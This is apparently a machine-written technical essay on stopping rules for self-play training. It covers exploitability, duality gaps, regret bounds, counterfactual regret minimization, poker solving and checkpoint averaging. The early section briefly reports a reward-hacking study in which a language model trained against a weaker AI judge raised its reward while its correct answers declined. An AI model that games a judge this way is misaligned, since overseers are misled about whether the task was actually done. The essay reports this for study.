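# When to stop self-play training: bounding the exploitability of the resulting policy

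## Self-play, zero-sum games and the definition of exploitability

Self-play trains an agent by having it compete against copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. The program's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions, possibly at random. For example, a poker program's policy turns cards and bets into probabilities of folding, calling or raising. Similarly, a language model's policy turns a prompt into probabilities over texts. Training changes the policy many thousands of times, and engineers save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals. The scores produced during self-play are a poor basis for deciding when to stop training or which checkpoint to use.

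The rules of chess determine who won, but much of what people want from a language model has no such rule. A human or machine judge therefore supplies the reward, and the policy can then learn the judge's mistakes instead of the task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the stand-in reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report a clear example in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker, frozen Gemini model as judge. When the model answered without an opponent, its reward kept climbing while the share of correct answers fell. The team could see this only because it had kept the correct answers for checking.

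*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2022) traces self-play to the 1950s and Arthur Samuel's checkers program, in which both sides used and kept updating the same function for evaluating positions. TD-Gammon later reached expert level at backgammon through self-play, and a successor of the Go program AlphaGo learned without human games. In what Hernandez and colleagues call naive self-play, the opponent is always the latest version of the policy. Other schemes mix in older checkpoints. For example, the agents that reached superhuman level at the team game Dota 2 played 80% of their training games against their current selves and the rest against past ones. The two sides can also have different roles. In the debate training of Kenton and colleagues, one model both proposes solutions and criticises them, and it learns from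 both roles.

### Zero-sum games and their value

Let the first player use policy μ and the second player policy ν, and write u(μ, ν) for the first player's expected payoff. The game is zero-sum if the second player's expected payoff is always −u(μ, ν), so that whatever one side gains the other loses. A constant-sum game differs only by a fixed total. In the debate game just mentioned, the judge model votes eight times on whether the solver wins; with six votes in favour the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Subtracting a half from each payoff makes the game zero-sum and leaves unchanged which policy is best against which. (Penalties for overlong critiques and badly formatted output sit outside this arrangement, so even here the total is only roughly constant.)

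Suppose the first player has to commit to a policy and the opponent, knowing it, replies as harmfully as possible. The most that the first player can secure is the largest of these worst cases. Reverse the order of commitment and the second player can hold the first player's payoff down to some ceiling. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the floor and the ceiling coincide in every finite game of this kind, provided that the players may randomise. Their common level is the value of the game:

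v = max_μ min_ν u(μ, ν) = min_ν max_μ u(μ, ν)

In a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors, neither side has an advantage, so v = 0. If the two sides have different roles, v can take any value and is usually unknown.

A best response is a policy with the highest payoff against a fixed opponent. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, and an ε-equilibrium when neither player could gain more than ε by changing policy alone. Equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, a property that *Student of Games* (2021) uses. If the two players take their policies from different equilibria, those policies still form an equilibrium. It therefore makes sense to evaluate a single checkpoint without considering the opponent policy it was paired with. Interchangeability does not hold in general outside two-player zero-sum games.

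### Exploitability and the worst-case guarantee

During self-play nobody knows which opponent the finished policy will eventually face. In *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) this is the reason for evaluating policies by their worst-case return. Exploitability expresses that worst case as a shortfall from the value. With the definitions of *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two players' exploitabilities are

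e₁(μ) = v − min_ν u(μ, ν)

e₂(ν) = max_μ u(μ, ν) − v

Neither can be negative, since no policy secures more than the value, and both are zero exactly when the two policies form an equilibrium. Their sum is the duality gap:

gap(μ, ν) = e₁(μ) + e₂(ν) = max_μ′ u(μ′, ν) − min_ν′ u(μ, ν′)

The last expression does not contain the value v, so anyone who can compute a best response to each side can measure the gap without knowing it.

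Exploitability is worth measuring because a policy μ with exploitability at most ε earns at least v − ε, in expectation, against every opponent. To prove this, let ν be any opponent. The payoff u(μ, ν) is at least the minimum of u(μ, ·) over all opponents. By definition that minimum equals v − e₁(μ), which is at least v − ε, so u(μ, ν) ≥ v − ε. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the second player.

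The proof is short because the definition of exploitability already takes a minimum over all possible opponents, including one that has studied the policy's weights for a year and one that nobody has built yet. The result only holds on average, so a policy with zero exploitability can still lose a particular game of poker because of bad cards.

If a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, a policy that plays rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.3 has an exploitability of 0.1. An opponent who always plays rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so they average 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 per round. Always playing scissors averages 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and always playing paper averages 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Any random mixture gives a weighted average of these three results, so no opponent can expect more than 0.1 per round. Over a thousand rounds, the policy's expected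 loss is therefore at most 100 points against any opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform policy, which plays each move with probability one third, has exploitability 0. It also earns 0 on average against an opponent who always plays rock, although always playing paper would win a point per round. Low exploitability therefore limits how much a policy can lose on average, but doesn't measure how well it beats weak players.

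### One word for several quantities

Published figures for exploitability are not always comparable, because papers use the word for different quantities. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) uses the one-player shortfall defined above. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) and *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) use the sum over both players, which other papers call NashConv. *Student of Games* uses half that sum. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) averages the possible gains over all n players, which for two players is also half the sum. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on reproducing published results, had to convert between NashConv and exploitability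 before comparing results, and some of the poker results were in thousandths of a blind (a forced bet) per hand.

The rock-paper-scissors policy shows how far the conventions differ:

| Quantity | Both players use (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | One player uses it, the other plays uniformly |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's own shortfall | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0 |
| Sum (duality gap, NashConv) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Half the sum (per-player average) | 0.1 | 0.05 |

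The bottom right entry is the most important. A policy with a reported exploitability of 0.05 can still lose 0.1 per round to the right opponent, because the reported figure is an average that includes the other player's less exploitable policy. Fan and Farina state that if the average over n players is ε, a single player may still gain as much as nε by deviating.

The term ε-equilibrium can introduce a similar factor of two. It usually means that each player can gain at most ε by deviating. The duality gap is the sum of the two gains, so it is at most 2ε, and in the worst case it is entirely due to one player's policy. A player's policy from an ε-equilibrium therefore guarantees that player only v − 2ε, unless the paper defines ε through the sum, as *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* does. From here on, exploitability means the one-player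 shortfall and duality gap means the sum.

### Why the self-play score is no stopping signal

In a symmetric zero-sum game, every policy has an expected score of 0 against itself. Swapping the seats reverses the sign of the payoff, so u(μ, μ) = −u(μ, μ). In rock-paper-scissors, the policy (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the uniform policy both score 0 against themselves, and so does a policy that always plays rock, whose exploitability is 1, the largest possible. When Hernandez and colleagues tabulate win rates between checkpoints, they set the entries for a policy against itself to 50%. A training run could therefore go from a policy with low exploitability to one with high exploitability without changing its self-play score.

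In a game where the two players have different roles, the score does change during training, but Kenton and colleagues point out that the win rate or reward can stay stable while both players are still changing their strategies. They therefore ran cross-play, matching each side's checkpoints against opponents saved slightly earlier and slightly later, to see whether either side was still improving.

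In adversarial games, an agent's reward depends on its opponent. Unity therefore warns in *ELO Rating System*, a manual page for developers who train game agents, that cumulative reward may not be a meaningful measure of progress, and recommends Elo ratings instead. Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, estimate the probability that one player beats another from the difference between their ratings. They are a better measure than reward when players' strength can be ranked on a single scale. But no ratings can represent the results of rock-paper-scissors, because rock would have to be rated above scissors, scissors above paper, and paper above rock.

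Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play relies on the same assumption. They describe self-play as a loop that freezes the current policy, finds a policy that beats it, and makes that the current policy. The loop produces general progress only if a policy that beats the latest version also beats the earlier ones, as it does in transitive games. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between parametrised agents, such as neural networks, splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Most games have both, and in the cyclic part a policy's wins against some opponents are balanced by losses against others.

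In the example, the engineers' loop starts from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the best response to that policy is to always play paper. The next policies are always scissors, always rock, and then always paper again. Each new policy beats its predecessor on average, and from the second step onwards it wins every round. But exploitability jumps from 0.1 to 1 at the first step and stays there. If the engineers rate each checkpoint only against the one before it, the rating keeps rising for as long as training continues.

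Real learners take smaller steps than this, but they can still cycle. In *GARIP* (2026), a paper on making the last policy of a self-play run converge, naive gradient ascent on rock-paper-scissors orbits the edge of the strategy space and never settles at the uniform policy. Hernandez and colleagues trained neural networks on a version of the game with ten rounds per match and a memory of the last three rounds. Under naive self-play, each checkpoint tended to beat the one just before it but alternated between winning and losing against more distant ones. On Connect Four, a far more transitive game, self-play made slow progress, with later checkpoints beating earlier ones 53% of the time on average.

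It is less clear how much of this carries over to serious games. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a cycle among successive self-play agents at Xiangqi (Chinese chess), but also finds that cycles are less common among strategies with very high or very low average win rates. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across more than 7,000 training runs, elaborate algorithms designed to address the supposed failure of naive self-play did no better than generic policy gradient methods. Cycling is therefore a risk that some well-tuned runs avoid, but the self-play score does not distinguish those runs from the others.

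Cross-play between checkpoints can expose a cycle that doesn't show up in the self-play score, but it can't test the policy against opponents that the run never produced. Balduzzi and colleagues give a minimal example in which someone has seen only rock and paper. Paper looks like the better strategy to them, and the data contain no evidence of scissors.

### An iteration count, a measured bound or a proxy

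Stopping criteria for self-play fall into three kinds, which support different conclusions about the final checkpoint.

For some algorithms, a convergence theorem gives the number of iterations to run. The theorem shows that the duality gap after T iterations lies below a known function of T, typically by bounding regret, the amount by which a player could have done better with the best single strategy in hindsight. Training can stop once this bound falls to the largest tolerable gap, without any need for a test opponent. However, the run must satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and the bound may apply to a different policy from the one saved. *Easy as ABCs* (D'Amico-Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that for counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard algorithm for poker, it is the average policy that converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

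A measured bound on exploitability does not depend on how training went. It comes from freezing a checkpoint, computing a best response to it and recording the payoff. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, *GARIP* does this by brute force over the 64 deterministic strategies. The average policy of naive self-play had an exploitability of 0.373, against 0.076 for the paper's own method and 0.043 for fictitious play with exact best responses, an older scheme in which each player answers the opponent's average past play. Magnetic mirror descent scored 0.54 in the same neural-network test, worse than naive self-play, so a method still needs to be measured even when it has convergence theory behind it. The approach also works beyond toy games. Rudolph and colleagues released exact exploitability computations for five large games along with their 2025 comparison.

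For the largest games, and for language models, nobody can compute the exact best response, so evaluators substitute whatever strong opponent they can find or train. Any opponent ν gives a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, e₁(μ) ≥ v − u(μ, ν), but a guarantee requires an upper bound. Even when an attack fails, a better attacker might still succeed.

A proxy is any quantity, such as reward, Elo rating or win rate, that engineers watch for a plateau because it is easy to compute and they hope it moves with exploitability. *RL-ADA* (Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji, 2026) describes an explicit stopping rule based on win rate, used at the company Centific to train a customer-support model against a second model that plays an evasive bank customer. After at least three matches, training stops once the support model's win rate is at least 60% in two successive matches and differs by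 no more than 5 percentage points between them. Otherwise, training stops after eight matches. The paper describes this criterion as an empirical surrogate for exploitability.

The support model's win rates over five matches were 0.59, 0.68, 0.56, 0.64 and 0.62, at which point the rule fired. The win rate fell in the third and fifth matches, each time just after the customer model had retrained. The standard deviation is 0.08 per match, and Narayanan and colleagues treat differences under about 0.10 as indicating direction only, so the rule's tolerance of 0.05 is too small for these data to resolve. More data would fix that, but the customer model in the fifth match would still be the product of only one more round of training. The win rate of 0.62 against it is therefore an upper bound on the support model's worst-case win rate and gives no lower bound. The two models also earn separately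 designed rewards that do not sum to a constant, so the game has no value in the sense defined above from which to measure a shortfall. Narayanan and colleagues say that they chose the thresholds pragmatically. For deployment, they propose a stricter gate on scenarios such as fraud, requiring a win rate of at least 90%, again against the latest customer model.

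## How many iterations a convergence bound requires

The iteration counts that convergence theorems provide come from bounds on regret. Suppose two players meet for T rounds of a zero-sum game and change their policies as they learn, so that the first player uses μ₁, …, μ_T and the second uses ν₁, …, ν_T. The first player's regret, measured against the best single policy in hindsight, is

R₁ = max_μ Σₜ u(μ, νₜ) − Σₜ u(μₜ, νₜ)

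The second player wants u to be small, so their regret is

R₂ = Σₜ u(μₜ, νₜ) − min_ν Σₜ u(μₜ, ν)

Whatever the first player won, the second player lost, so the payoffs that they actually received cancel when the two regrets are added:

R₁ + R₂ = max_μ Σₜ u(μ, νₜ) − min_ν Σₜ u(μₜ, ν)

Now let μ̄ and ν̄ be the average policies. To play an average policy, a player draws one of their T past policies at random before each game and sticks to it. Any policy μ that faces ν̄ therefore earns the average of its payoffs against ν₁, …, ν_T, and dividing by T turns the right-hand side into the duality gap:

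(R₁ + R₂) / T = max_μ u(μ, ν̄) − min_ν u(μ̄, ν) = gap(μ̄, ν̄)

This is an equality, and it holds for any two sequences of policies, however the players chose them. For example, the best-response loop in rock-paper-scissors cycles through paper, scissors and rock, each with an exploitability of 1. If the current policy always plays itself, it scores 0 in every round, and after three rounds no fixed move would have scored better than 0 against the moves played. Both regrets are therefore 0, and so is the gap of the average policy, which is the uniform policy.

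If a learning method keeps each player's total regret over T iterations below a known function of T, the sum of the two limits divided by T bounds the gap. Engineers can set this bound to the gap they want and solve for T before training. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues state in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* that if each player's average regret is below ε, the average policies form a 2ε-equilibrium.

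The identity can also be used to certify the gap during training. Each player keeps a running total of what each of their strategies would have earned against the opponent's policies so far. A player's regret is the largest of these totals minus what the player actually earned. The sum of the two regrets divided by T is the exact gap, so training can stop as soon as this is small enough, which may be long before it reaches the number of iterations computed in advance. However, this requires the expected payoff of every strategy in every round. If the players only see the results of sampled games, the totals and the gap are estimates. In a large game, finding the best single policy in hindsight is the same problem as computing a best response to the opponent's average policy, so certifying the gap this way takes at least as much computation as measuring exploitability directly.

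### The count for multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights, or Hedge, is a learning rule with a short proof. Each player has N strategies, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the first player receives u, the second can receive 1 − u instead of −u, which leaves the regrets unchanged. Every strategy starts with a weight of 1, and each player chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to their weights. After round t, the player multiplies the weight of each strategy i by exp(η gₜ(i)), where gₜ(i) is what that strategy would have earned in the round and η is a small learning rate.

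The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at N. In round t it grows by the average of exp(η gₜ(i)) over the player's choices. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, that average is at most exp(η mₜ + η²/8), where mₜ is the player's expected payoff in the round. After T rounds, the total weight is therefore at most N · exp(η Σₜ mₜ + η²T/8). It is also at least the weight of the best strategy alone, which is exp(ηG) if that strategy would have earned G in total. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

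G − Σₜ mₜ ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The left-hand side is the player's regret. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). Both players' regrets together, divided by T, give

gap(μ̄, ν̄) ≤ 2 √(ln N / 2T)

so T = 2 ln N / gap² iterations are always enough.

| Strategies per player | Largest acceptable gap | Iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | about 92,100 |
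| 100 | 0.001 | about 9.21 million |
| 1 million | 0.01 | about 276,000 |
| 10⁸⁶ | 0.01 | about 3.96 million |

The number of iterations required grows with the inverse square of the target gap, so a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many iterations. The number of strategies matters much less, because the requirement grows only with its logarithm. If payoffs span a range Δ instead of 1, the number of iterations is multiplied by Δ².

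The last row of the table corresponds roughly to Leduc hold'em, a six-card version of poker used in research. It has more than 10⁸⁶ deterministic strategies, because a strategy specifies an action for every situation that could arise. Four million iterations would be feasible, but each one would have to update 10⁸⁶ weights.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

In 2007, Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which avoids that list of strategies by storing regrets for individual decisions. Each decision corresponds to an information set, a group of situations that the player to move cannot tell apart. In poker, the situations in an information set share the player's own cards, the cards on the table and the betting so far, and differ in the opponent's cards. Leduc hold'em has only 288 information sets.

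CFR begins with a policy that chooses uniformly at every information set. In each iteration, the program goes through the game tree with both players' current policies. For every action a at every information set I, it calculates how much more the player would have earned by taking a than by following their current policy at I. It multiplies this difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to I if the player were trying to get there, and adds the result to a running total for I and a. "Counterfactual" refers to this weighting, which ignores how likely the player's own policy is to reach I.

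A rule called regret matching sets the next policy from the running totals. The player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If the totals at some information set are −4 for folding, 3 for calling and 1 for raising, the player will next fold with probability 0, call with 0.75 and raise with 0.25. If no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly. The program also keeps an average of all policies so far. At each information set, it weights each policy by how likely the player was to reach that set under that policy.

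Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's overall average regret is no larger than the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. They also prove that regret matching keeps each of these below Δ√A/√T, where Δ is the payoff range and A the largest number of actions at any decision. With n₁ and n₂ information sets for the two players, the identity gives

gap(μ̄, ν̄) ≤ Δ (n₁ + n₂) √A / √T

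In Kuhn poker, payoffs run from −2 to 2, and there are 12 information sets with two actions each. CFR therefore needs at most 46 million iterations to reach a gap of 0.01. In a game this small, multiplicative weights over each player's 64 deterministic strategies is guaranteed to reach the same gap in fewer iterations, about 1.3 million. CFR has the advantage in larger games because its storage grows with the number of information sets, while the number of deterministic strategies grows exponentially.

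To test CFR on two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, Zinkevich and colleagues first had to shrink the game. They sorted card sequences into ten groups of similar strength per betting round and treated all sequences in a group alike, which cut the number of information sets from about 3 × 10¹⁴ to 57 million. They also sampled the cards, so each iteration visited only 18,496 of the 1.65 trillion game states. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The average policy was exploitable by less than 13 thousandths after 200 million iterations and by 2.2 thousandths after 2 billion, which took less than 14 days on four processors.

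The formula would not have predicted this result. With 57 million information sets, three actions and 2 billion iterations, it limits the gap to about 2,200 times the payoff range, but the gap can never exceed the payoff range. It would take about 10¹⁶ iterations for the bound to fall below that range. Zinkevich and colleagues mention a much tighter bound for poker that does not depend on how finely the cards are grouped, but they learned how good their policy was by measuring its exploitability.

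The figure of 2.2 also applies only to the shrunken game. In the full game, an opponent who distinguishes hands that the policy treats as identical may win more, and at the time nobody could compute how much more. Zinkevich and colleagues therefore also played their policies against other poker programs.

### Choosing the tolerance: limit hold'em

In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported solving the full game without grouping any hands. Because an iterative method like CFR approaches an equilibrium without reaching it exactly, they called the game essentially solved once a person could not tell the policy from a perfect one with 95% confidence after a lifetime of play.

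To turn this into a number, they imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years without a day off, which comes to about 61 million hands. This person knows the best response to the policy and never makes a mistake. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets), so the average over a lifetime has a standard deviation of 5/√61,320,000. One time in 20, luck pushes a normally distributed average at least 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value. The threshold is therefore

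1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

which Bowling and colleagues rounded to one thousandth of a big blind. If the policy's exploitability is below that, the perfect opponent has at least a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after 70 years.

CFR+ is a variant of CFR that goes through the entire game tree each iteration and never lets a running total fall below zero. An action that has looked bad for a long time can therefore return as soon as it proves useful, without first offsetting a large negative total. A faster best-response algorithm, published in 2011, made it possible to measure exploitability in the full game after each iteration. On a cluster of 200 machines, CFR+ reduced exploitability to 0.986 thousandths of a big blind in 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days.

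The same measurements place the dealer's value between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The width of this interval, 2.0, is the duality gap of the single-hand game. The exploitability of 0.986 is about half the gap, as expected when a player alternates between the two seats.

The team could not have chosen this stopping point by calculating an iteration count in advance. The full game has 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets even after removing symmetries, so the general CFR bound doesn't rule out any level of exploitability until after more than 5 × 10²⁶ iterations. The regret identity also covers only the average policy, which the team computed but discarded after finding it more exploitable than the current policy, so their claim rests entirely on the measured best response.

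The lifetime argument also applies to other games. If the result of one game has standard deviation σ and the policy will play n games, the tolerance is 1.64σ/√n. For 10,000 games scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with σ about 0.5, the tolerance is about 0.008. But n should reflect how the policy will be used. A program that plays many people at once can play 61 million hands in far less than 70 years. If it plays a hundred times as many, the tolerance falls to a tenth, and under a 1/√T bound the required number of iterations rises a hundredfold. The criterion also concerns whether anyone could detect the flaw, rather than the size of the total loss. Over 61 million hands, an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand still amounts to an expected loss of about 60,000 big blinds.

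### What changes with a neural network

CFR+ stored separate numbers for every information set in limit hold'em, and the compressed data took up 10.9 terabytes. Larger games need a neural network that generalises to situations it has not seen, and the bound must then account for its errors. *Student of Games* describes a program that uses such a network to play chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a mostly hidden fugitive. Before each move, the program runs a version of CFR on a search tree that starts small and grows. Where the tree ends, the network, trained by self-play, estimates how much the rest of the game is worth to each player.

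The paper's Theorem 1 bounds the total regret of player i after T iterations of this search:

Rᵢ ≤ Σₜ |F(Lₜ)| ε + Σₛ |Sᵢ(s)| U √(AT)

Here Lₜ is the search tree at iteration t, and F(Lₜ) is its frontier, the set of unfinished positions where the network's estimates have error ε. The sum is over positions s inside the final tree. |Sᵢ(s)| is the number of private situations player i could be in at s, for example the 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. U is the largest difference in value between any two strategies, and A is again the largest number of actions.

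Dividing the bound by T gives a bound on the average regret. For a tree of fixed size, the search term shrinks as 1/√T, as in ordinary CFR. The approximation-error term becomes the average frontier size times ε, and more searching does not remove it. If the tree keeps growing, its frontier can grow too, so longer searches may increase this term.

A full game involves one search after another, and each has to fit together with those before it. Theorem 2 covers the policy that results from an initial search and D further ones. Its exploitability is at most

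(5D + 2) (Fε + NU√(A/T))

where F and N now bound the size of the frontier and the interior of the tree. Suppose that a game takes ten further searches, that the frontier has 1,000 positions and that the target is 0.01. Even with unlimited search, ε would have to be below about 0.0000002.

T is the number of search iterations during play, so neither theorem gives the number of training steps to run. Training affects the bounds only through ε, which engineers cannot determine from the training loss. The loss is an average over situations that came up in self-play, while ε is the maximum error over all public positions and all beliefs that the players could hold about each other's private information, including combinations that never occurred in training. *Student of Games* argues that training converges to the optimal values in the limit, but this assumes a memory that can store every position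 exactly and may need to be exponentially large.

The paper therefore measures exploitability in two games small enough to allow it, Leduc hold'em and a reduced Scotland Yard with two detectives and five rounds. It evaluates networks saved at different points of a single training run, each with several amounts of search. Because the search involves chance, the paper repeats every evaluation with 50 random seeds and reports the lowest, average and highest exploitability. In both games, exploitability fell fairly quickly as training went on, and more search lowered it further. This is the direction Theorem 1 would suggest, but the curves do not test the size of the bound because the paper does not measure ε.

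With some other methods, exploitability in Leduc hold'em did not decline this way. The best run of A2C, a standard policy gradient method, levelled off at 78 thousandths of a chip per hand. Two versions of Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, ended at about 900 and 1,300. A tree search without CFR's guarantee got no lower than 465, and with one group of settings, raising the number of simulations from 1,000 to 10,000 increased its exploitability slightly, from 1,323 to 1,348.

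For full-size no-limit hold'em, *Student of Games* reports match results instead. The program beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available poker program, by an average of 7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. It also won an average of 434 thousandths per hand against an opponent designed to find weaknesses but restricted to folding and calling. Both opponents lost, so the lower bounds on exploitability from these matches are negative and therefore uninformative.

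### Why the counts are usually too high and when they lapse

A worst-case bound can require far more iterations than a game needs. In rock-paper-scissors, payoffs span a range of 2, so the formula for multiplicative weights gives about 87,900 iterations for a gap of 0.01. But the algorithm starts with equal weights, which are already the equilibrium. Every move earns 0 on average against a uniform opponent, so the weights stay equal and the true gap is 0 from the first iteration.

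A regret bound requires so many iterations because it has to hold against every possible sequence of opponents, including one chosen to make learning as hard as possible. In self-play, the opponent is another learner that changes gradually and is not trained to maximise regret. The CFR bound is even looser because it assumes that regret is as large as possible at every information set at once. In a real run, many information sets involve easy decisions or lie on paths that the opponent soon stops taking.

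Theoretical work has reduced part of this difference. Burch's doctoral thesis (2017) derives tighter regret bounds for CFR. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) prove an additional regret bound for the CFR+ updating rule, but offer it only as a hint about why the algorithm does so well. In practice, an iteration count calculated in advance is most useful as an upper limit on training, which can stop earlier if the measured gap is small enough.

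Iteration counts are also a poor measure of computation when the algorithms differ. D'Amico-Wong and colleagues note that in a game of depth D with A actions per move, plain CFR may update on the order of A^D information sets per iteration, whereas Q-learning follows a single line of play and updates about D. With three actions and a depth of 20, that is about 3.5 billion updates per iteration against 20. One iteration of CFR+ on limit hold'em took 61 minutes, while the sampled version of CFR on the shrunken game completed about 1,700 iterations per second.

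Although a bound that is too high only wastes computing time, one whose assumptions fail can end training too early, with no sign of the problem in the iteration count. One such assumption is the learning rule. Boltzmann Q-learning chooses actions by a formula very similar to multiplicative weights, but D'Amico-Wong and colleagues note that it fails to converge to an equilibrium in games such as poker. Inserting its iteration count into a formula for CFR would therefore give a meaningless figure.

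CFR's bound also requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or the order in which they saw it. In *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012) note that the original guarantees do not apply without it, and they prove a replacement bound for one class of imperfect-recall games. Some strong poker programs have used imperfect recall without a guarantee because it saves memory. A language model whose context window is shorter than the conversation also has imperfect recall, so the original guarantees do not apply to it either.

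The convergence bound for the search in *Student of Games* also requires that positions stay in the tree once added. If the program kept removing and re-adding positions to save memory, total regret might grow in proportion to T, and average regret would then stop shrinking.

Finally, the regret identity holds only if the players' payoffs sum to a constant. Otherwise the payoffs they received don't cancel when the two regrets are added, and low regret doesn't imply a small gap. CFR can still drive both regrets towards zero in games without a constant sum, but D'Amico-Wong and colleagues note that it guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. That pattern may depend on coordination between the players, so one player's policy has no guaranteed payoff against a new opponent.

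## Which checkpoint to keep: the last policy, the average or a mixture

The regret identity bounds the duality gap of the average policy, but engineers usually deploy the last policy, which is the one on disk when a self-play run ends. For many algorithms, no theorem bounds the last policy's exploitability. In limit hold'em, the current policy from CFR+ happened to be less exploitable than the average, but the team knew this only because they measured both.

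Convergence theorems can also cover the best iterate. In *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond*, Goktas and Greenwald (2022) give two algorithms. The first comes within ε of equilibrium after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε, but only on average. The second applies to more games, and they prove that its best iterate approaches a point where small changes no longer reduce exploitability. They prove convergence of the last iterate only under stronger conditions. A best-iterate guarantee means that some checkpoint in the run is good, but finding it still requires measuring exploitability.

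### How play circles an equilibrium

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Let x be the first player's probability of heads minus their probability of tails, and y the same difference for the second player. The first player's expected payoff is xy, and the equilibrium is x = y = 0. An opponent who knows x can reduce the first player's expected payoff to −|x|, so the players' exploitabilities are |x| and |y|.

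Under gradient play, each player moves a small step η in the direction that improves their own payoff:

x ← x + ηy

y ← y − ηx

Each step rotates the point (x, y) around the equilibrium and multiplies its distance from it by √(1 + η²). Suppose η = 0.01, the first player starts by showing heads 60% of the time, and the second starts at 50%. Each lap then takes about 628 iterations and is about 3% wider than the one before.

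| Iterations | Duality gap of the last policies | Duality gap of the average policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.0025 |
| 30,000 | 0.92 | 0.0037 |

The average is close to equilibrium because deviations on opposite sides of a lap cancel out. It gets slightly worse between 10,000 and 30,000 iterations because the step size is fixed. For the average to keep improving, longer runs need a smaller step size, just as they needed a smaller learning rate with multiplicative weights.

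The exploitability of a player's last policy also depends on where in the lap training stops. After 30,000 iterations, the first player's exploitability is 0.03 and the second player's is 0.90. A quarter of a lap later, these values have roughly swapped. Multiplicative weights also spiral outwards in this game, and Rudolph and colleagues note that policy gradient dynamics in games with hidden information generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically.

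### Averaging policies is not averaging weights

Averaging the checkpoints' network weights can give a policy very different from the average of their policies. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and shows heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ab)). One checkpoint has weights 4 and 1 and shows heads 98% of the time, and another has weights 1 and −4 and shows heads 2% of the time. A player who picks one of the two at random before each game shows heads half the time, which nobody can exploit. A network with the averaged weights, 2.5 and −1.5, shows tails 98% of the time and has an exploitability of 0.95.

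Averaging the action probabilities separately at each decision also gives the wrong policy in games with several moves. Suppose one poker policy always raises on its first turn and calls on its second, while another always folds on its first turn and would also fold on its second. A player who picks one of them with equal probability before each game reaches the second turn in half of the games and always calls there. The averaged policy would call there only half the time. CFR avoids this error by weighting each policy by how likely the player was to reach the decision under that policy.

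Drawing one of the past policies before each game requires storing all of them. Neural fictitious self-play instead trains a second network to imitate a large sample of past moves. This saves storage but adds imitation error.

Averaging a model's weights can still be useful over a short stretch of training. For their two largest games, Fan and Farina evaluate a moving average of the model that keeps 99.9% of its old value at each iteration. After 40,000 iterations, about 95% of the average comes from the last 3,000. Averaging such similar checkpoints smooths out the noise from individual batches of games. But the result is not the average policy in the regret identity, which weights all iterations equally.

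### Making the last policy converge

Optimistic updates counter the circling by anticipating the opponent's next move. In matching pennies, the first player assumes the opponent will keep moving in the same direction, and so replaces y with 2y minus the previous y. The second player does the same. With η = 0.01, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 0.005% per iteration, the same rate at which it grew under the ordinary updates. It falls from 0.2 to 0.12 after 10,000 iterations and to 0.0013 after 100,000. With η = 0.1, it takes only about 1,000 iterations to reach the same distance.

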